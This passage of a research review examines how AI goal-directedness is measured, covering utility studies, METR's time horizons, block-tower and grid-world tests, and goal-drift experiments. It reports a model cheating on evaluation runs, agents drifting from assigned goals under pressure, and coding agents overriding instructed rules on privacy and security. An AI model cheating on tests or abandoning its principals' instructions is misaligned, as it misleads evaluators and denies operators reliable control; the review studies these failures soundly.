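where Φ turns a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 0.5, and a distance of 1 gives 0.84.

Larger models fitted this description better. Cyclic preferences, like those in the money pump, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely instead of picking from a pair, the largest chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In one disturbing case, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

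That ratio is inferred by fitting a curve of the form U = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries share the same a, the ratio of lives is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A slight preference between countries therefore produces a large ratio when the model's utility depends only weakly on the number of lives. With a difference in b of 0.23, the ratio is about 10 if a is 0.1, but 1.26 if a is 1.

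Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the forced choice in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). When they also offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it mostly took that instead of ranking people by nationality. A leaning that disappears when the model may decline to choose is poor evidence of what it would do with real power over people's lives, though a forced choice can still reveal a real leaning, as a tie-break does. What a language model says it wants can also differ from what guides its actions. The free answers reduce this problem somewhat, but they are still answers to questions rather than actions.

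Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked about consistency in a different sense in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether models that fail do so in the same way each time, as a system with a wrong goal would, or unpredictably. They ran each model repeatedly on the same task and divided its error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

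Suppose two robots are meant to stop on a mark. One always stops 3 centimetres past it. The other stops 3 centimetres past it half the time and 3 centimetres short the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first robot's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally consistent or less so. The researchers infer that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

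The measurements are useful, but they don't fully support the inference, because capability confounds them as it does other measures based on behaviour. A model that gives different guesses on each run because a question is too hard for it may still be trying to answer correctly every time.

The two studies are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, which removes the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model could have consistent preferences on average and still behave erratically on any one run. Both studies used models that stronger ones have since replaced, and neither followed an agent through days of work, during which its goal might drift.

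### One set of runs, three results

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of its runs. The horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon |
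|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | About 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten runs on tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in two and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If we discard the runs in which it cheats, it succeeds in four out of six, or 67 per cent. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Under either of the last two methods, its horizon is longer than these tasks.

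If we count cheating as failure, we judge the runs by what the people who set the tasks wanted, and if we count it as success, we judge them by the score alone, as a reward based on automated tests would. Discarding the runs where the model cheated doesn't correspond to anybody's goal. It measures how often the model succeeds when it doesn't cheat, which overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly had it tried.

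None of the three figures shows which goal the model was pursuing. An honest success satisfies both the people who set the task and the scoring program, so it doesn't show which of them the model was trying to satisfy. Cheating is better evidence that the score guides the model, but the model might also have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Testers could check this by stating the rule plainly, confirming that the model can apply it to examples, and running the tasks again. If the model still cheats, it is much less likely that it misunderstood the rule.

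## Measuring goal-directedness in language-model agents

Most tests of AI agents measure how well they do at a task. In navigation, for example, a common score is the average over test runs of

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

as Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents. S is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 if it does not, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that takes 20 steps where 10 would do scores 0.5. An agent that never arrives scores 0, whether it could not find the way or had stopped trying. Lassiter and Bent define goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, so by their definition a less able agent is also less goal-directed.

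Developers have a practical reason to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has the ability but doesn't use it. A stronger model may solve the problem if the ability is missing, but if the ability is going unused, a stronger model may leave it unused too.

### Unwillingness and inability

Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

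GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Each term is an average level of performance. "Actual" is how well the model does, "random" is how well it would do by choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is the best it could do with its capabilities.

Suppose a model has four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must stack two of them to make the tallest tower it can. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The two tallest blocks average 9 and 8 cm, so a builder that knew every height exactly would average 17.0 cm. Say the model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm.

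- Relative to its capabilities: (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0) = 0.67
- Relative to the facts: (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.60

The lower score counts unavoidable errors against the model. Judged by its beliefs, though, the model may have done nothing wrong. If it measured each block once, roughly, and stacked the two that looked tallest, it chose the best tower given those measurements. Under the formula it scores lower for not taking more measurements, much as Russell and Norvig fault the man who crosses a road without looking. This is close to an evidence-relative standard that also counts the evidence a model could easily have gathered.

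### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks. The models typed commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b", and the program returned the result.

| Task | What the model must do | Subtasks that measure its capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimate the height of one block |
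| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | List the possible divisions, work out their heights, pick the best |
| Plan and Execute | Find the best division and build it | The same three, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Find and build the best division of blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

A single measurement of a block's height is typically off by 10 per cent, or about 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging sixteen measurements of that block reduces the typical error to about 0.2 cm. The models are told that repeated measurements help and that they may take as many as they like. To make Plan and Execute harder, the program replaces one action in five with a random one and adds a random Wikipedia excerpt to one reply in five.

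Nobody can observe achievable performance directly, so the researchers simulate it from the model's performance on the subtasks. For Information Gathering, they take a set of blocks, add to each true height an error drawn from the model's errors in estimating single blocks, and stack the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.4, 8.0 and 6.0 cm, and the errors drawn are −0.2, −0.5, +0.3 and +0.1 cm. The estimates are then 8.8, 7.9, 8.3 and 6.1 cm, so the simulation stacks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 17.0 cm instead of the best possible 17.4 cm. The average height of 10,000 such towers is the achievable performance. For the other tasks, the simulation also uses how many divisions the model listed, how badly it misjudged their heights, and how far its finished towers were from the ones it was supposed to build.

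### How the models did

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several were fully goal-directed on Cognitive Effort, where there are only 15 ways to divide the five blocks. Most fell short on the other tasks, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were too small to be sure.

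These two models scored very high on Plan and Execute, although no model did the task perfectly. They built towers about as well within the larger task as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, yet did no better than the others on the full task. Ranking the models by their task results alone would not have shown this difference.

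Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, though no block in the experiment was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

Taking fewer measurements can be reasonable, because a builder only has to find out which blocks are tallest, not how tall each one is. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. This was a better use of ten readings than spreading them evenly. The formula doesn't penalize taking fewer measurements, because it scores only the towers.

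The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues also ran a test in which a 15-block tower collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. Persistence at rebuilding matched the ranking "except for the Gemini models", which made up three of the eight models, so the test adds only modest support.

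Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the Information Gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers fell far short of what its capabilities allowed. The test covered only one model and one task, so we do not know whether other models respond the same way.

Developers have since replaced all eight models with much stronger ones, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on those. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act, but these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. We can therefore learn little from the results about how fully today's agents use their capabilities.

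### Whether combining subtasks is itself a capability

The formula treats any shortfall that the subtasks do not explain as unused capability. But if combining subtasks is a separate skill, a low score may mean that the model lacks that skill. For example, a cook who can chop, fry and season may still be unable to serve dinner for eight on time.

Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the tasks, though on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea for a division might not be the best. To test whether models get worse as a conversation grows longer, they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and finally for the towers. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length explains little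 of the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

This check rules out one explanation but leaves the cook's problem open, because the researchers did the combining for the model by deciding which block came next and making each height a separate goal. In the full task, the model has to work out how accurate its estimates must be to build the tower, which requires some sense of how much another reading would help.

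One could test for this by telling the model to measure each block ten times. If its tower then reaches 16.8 cm, it can carry results from one step to the next, and it had earlier either misjudged how many readings it needed or failed to take them despite judging correctly. One could distinguish these by first asking it how many readings a careful builder would take. If it answers "ten" and then takes one, it isn't acting on its own judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to this when it wrote that it should measure again and did not, but that is a single run.

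The subtasks can also make a model seem more goal-directed than it is. A model that is careless even when measuring a single block will appear less capable than it is. Suppose this lowers the estimate of its achievable performance from 16.8 to 16.3 cm. The same 16.2 cm tower then scores 1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92, which barely reflects the carelessness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible, but a model that is equally careless on both would get a full score.

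Rajcic and Søgaard object that judging a model against the best it could do works poorly when the goal is beyond the model's abilities. If a model's measuring skill limits it to a 15.1 cm tower, a one-millimetre difference in its average tower height moves its score from 0 to 1, so scores for weak models on hard tasks mean very little.

Finally, the score measures goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. Suppose that 40 readings would give a tower of 16.8 cm and 4 readings would give one of 16.2 cm, and that the model values avoiding a reading as much as 0.02 cm of height. It then values the first option at 16.8 − 0.8 = 16.0 and the second at 16.2 − 0.08 = 16.12. The model is right to stop early given both goals, but a user who wanted a tall tower would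 think it wasn't trying.

### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues handle the problem of capability differently, by examining what the model represents as well as what it does. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The whole grid was visible, so the model had nothing to explore or remember. They chose this setting after trying partly hidden grids, where the model walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also returned to dead ends.

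The researchers compared each move with the best available one. In completely open grids, every move was optimal, but in mazes only about two-thirds were. Accuracy also fell as the grids grew, from 97.3 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. We would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach the goal and finds some grids harder than others.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes didn't make the grids any harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on any of their measures. An agent that had only learned to head for the bottom right corner would have failed badly, as the CoinRun agent did when its coin moved.

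In another grid, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked its way to the goal. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which is almost the test that follows from Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75 per cent were towards the key.

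So the model usually treated the key only as a means, but it was still somewhat drawn to the key when it was no longer useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from games described in its training text. Both figures may overstate this attraction. The model picks up a key automatically when it steps on the key's square, so it may have collected some by accident, and some mistaken moves would head towards the key by chance.

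A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference would have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it. With about a hundred runs of each kind, the difference between those success rates could easily be due to chance. Because the routes were equally short, the model's preference for the one with the key is consistent with pursuing the goal while also having a weak preference for keys.

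### Maps and plans inside the model

A model might make a wrong move in a maze because it represents the maze incorrectly. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished. Given the coordinates of a square, each probe predicted what was there.

The best probes got about 70 per cent of squares right before the model reasoned, and 75.7 per cent in 11-by-11 grids. Linear probes got only 39.1 per cent right on those grids, so the information is there but not in a form that a linear probe can read well. The decoded maps nearly always marked the goal's square as the goal, but they also marked several of its neighbours and showed walls poorly. Even in the largest grids, the square rated most likely to be the goal was less than two steps from the real one on average. After the model reasoned,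 accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent.

Other probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The best probe overall got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For longer sequences, its accuracy was lower after reasoning. It predicted five moves in a row correctly 7.3 per cent of the time before reasoning and less often afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards choosing its next step.

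The comparison with random guessing overstates the evidence for a plan. Random guesses would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but paths through a grid often run straight. Suppose the model repeats its previous move 70 per cent of the time. A probe that decoded only the first move, with 41.5 per cent accuracy, and predicted the same move for the other four would get all five right in about 0.415 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 10 per cent of cases. Decoding the goal's rough location would also help, and neither method requires the model to store a sequence of moves.

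The researchers also judged the model's moves by its decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that many errors come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is an attempt to score the model relative to its own beliefs, which no test of behaviour alone can do.

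The idea is promising, but the evidence is not yet conclusive. The model's moves fitted the real grid better (86.9 per cent) than the decoded map that supposedly guided them. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move will quite often be correct on a slightly different map by chance. In mazes, where such chance matches are less likely, the decoded map accounted for only 37.4 per cent of mistakes. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and its goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

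Reading a map from the activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose moves, so Arghal and colleagues tried to change the map by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

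Despite that failure, the map may still be useful, because the model may hold the same information in several places and be unaffected by a change to one of them. But the causal claim remains unproved. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also pairs readouts with interventions, and checks whether the decoded sub-goal and the text the model writes after the intervention both match the intended sub-goal.

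### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent may begin by pursuing its assigned goal and later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift, and in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* they measure it in a simulated investment fund. The model manages the fund's shares under a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that sets its goal, which is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The best shares to hold differ between the two goals.

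Over 30 steps, each representing one quarter of trading, the model receives news of rivals doing better, emails from unhappy staff and investors, and technical questions unrelated to its task. If it starts buying shares in the wrong companies, it also receives articles praising its new direction. None of these messages contains an instruction to change its goal. The drift score is the proportion of available money the model invests in the right companies without pressure, minus the proportion it invests in them under pressure. If the model invests 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

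Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal of profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the model that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

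The size of that effect suggests that some of the drift occurred because it was unclear whose goal the agent should follow. A fund manager whose investors keep writing in about polluted groundwater might reasonably conclude that the fund's priorities had changed. The strong prompt rules out that interpretation. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers commonly train models to value.

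In a harder version, the prompt told the model to pursue profit temporarily as a means of reducing emissions later. The model had to detect when the fund had reached a certain size, then switch to low-emission shares and sell the others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when it had pursued profit for 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the old ones. Most models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

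To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's own past replies with nonsense and kept the messages it had received, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in the conversation, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

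If so, the model may still have its old goal in some sense and be acting out of habit, like an overtrained rat pressing its lever. Arike and colleagues asked each model at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually named one that differed from its instructions. These answers matched the models' behaviour, but a model that continues patterns might also base its answer on what it had been doing.

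### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a strong prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They scored each step by what the model held at that moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right shares − wrong shares) / total budget

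A fund with 70 per cent in the right shares and 30 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.3. If the 30 per cent is in cash instead, the fund scores 0.15. Unlike Arike and colleagues' cumulative score, this score can return to 0 if the model moves the whole fund back into the right shares.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction and usually drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude tended to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long phase of pursuing a temporary goal.

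In those long runs, models often put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. This could be drift, or the models may have interpreted their instructions as covering only new purchases. Menon and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing prompts with and without a sentence stating that the budget included shares already held. GPT-5-mini drifted only when the sentence was missing, so at least in that model the apparent drift came from an unclear instruction. The sentence made little difference for most of the other models.

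After 15 steps, they also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions, without announcing the change and with the earlier conversation still in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but they may not have noticed the new prompt. Announcing the change would show whether they were sticking to the old goal or didn't know about the new one.

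When the system prompt asked for profit and a user's message directly asked for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user. The same Gemini models had hardly drifted under 30 steps of indirect pressure, so we can't infer from low drift whose instructions a model will follow when two people openly disagree.

The last of these experiments simulated an emergency department. The system prompt told the model to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models followed the instruction, and they recovered from a bad history more easily than in the trading test. This is a success by the drift score, but many doctors would call it a disaster because a model that drifted would have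 saved lives.

### When instructions conflict with trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in ordinary programming work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents twelve requests in a row, along with a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to export user records without removing names, under an authorised data agreement. In some runs, the code included comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law.

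GPT-5 mini followed the rule about user records when nobody argued against it, but broke it almost every time under pressure. Given the opposite rule, to protect privacy, it hardly ever broke it, even when comments called for fuller data. When it was pressured to add a security check that it had been instructed to skip, its violation rate rose from zero to 100 per cent by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly on some rules, though it seldom broke any without pressure. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data against its instructions.

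The asymmetry suggests that training had given these agents their own preferences about privacy and security, which the prompt had not removed. But the comments were also evidence about what the company wanted. An agent that reads that the legal department has banned unprotected exports may think the old rule no longer applies, and in a real company it might be right. Anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment, though, and Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate orders.

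Some violations may have been simple mistakes. Saebo and colleagues counted violations by searching the code for set phrases, then had another language model look for signs that the agent had broken the rule deliberately. For GPT-5 mini's security check, the two counts agreed closely. But when agents under no pressure broke a rule about storing passwords in the code, the model found no pattern of deliberate violation, so those agents may simply have failed to follow the rule. The experiment shows that this sort of drift happens, but it used only ten runs of each kind and rather artificial rules, so it can't show how common the drift is.

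Developers may not need to train such drift out of every model. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the working models unchanged and trains a separate agent to watch them and steer them back when they drift. The supervised system may then stay on its goal even though the models inside it are as easily distracted as before, so whether goal-directedness has increased depends on whether we assess the whole system or the individual models.

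### What each test holds fixed

In all three kinds of test, researchers give the agent a goal and check whether its behavior departs from it. The tests differ in which aspects of the agent's knowledge and abilities they take into account, so they also differ in what, besides a lack of goal-directedness, could explain a poor result.

| Test | Goal | Knowledge and ability | Another explanation for a poor result |
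|---|---|---|---|
| Block towers | The task in the prompt | What the model could find out if it measured as well as it does in the subtask | It cannot combine the steps, or it also wants to finish quickly |
| Grid worlds | Reaching the goal square | The whole grid is visible, and probes estimate what the model represents | It cannot plan the route, or the probe misread its map |
| Goal drift | The system prompt | The same market data or code with and without pressure | It took the messages as news about what its employer wants |

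We can use the tests to check one another. For the model that keeps the wrong shares after its goal changes, we could follow Everitt and colleagues by showing it the same portfolio in a fresh conversation and asking which shares to sell. If it picks the right ones, it didn't lack the ability in the long conversation. We could then ask it, in the long conversation, whether its instructions cover shares it already holds. If it answers correctly and still doesn't sell, it probably didn't misunderstand the instructions either. A probe might show whether the model was still representing the new goal when it failed to sell, provided that changing the representation the probe reads also changes which shares the model sells.

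None of this would show what the model would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) studies this by letting models choose their own goals while learning, and finds that they choose differently from people.
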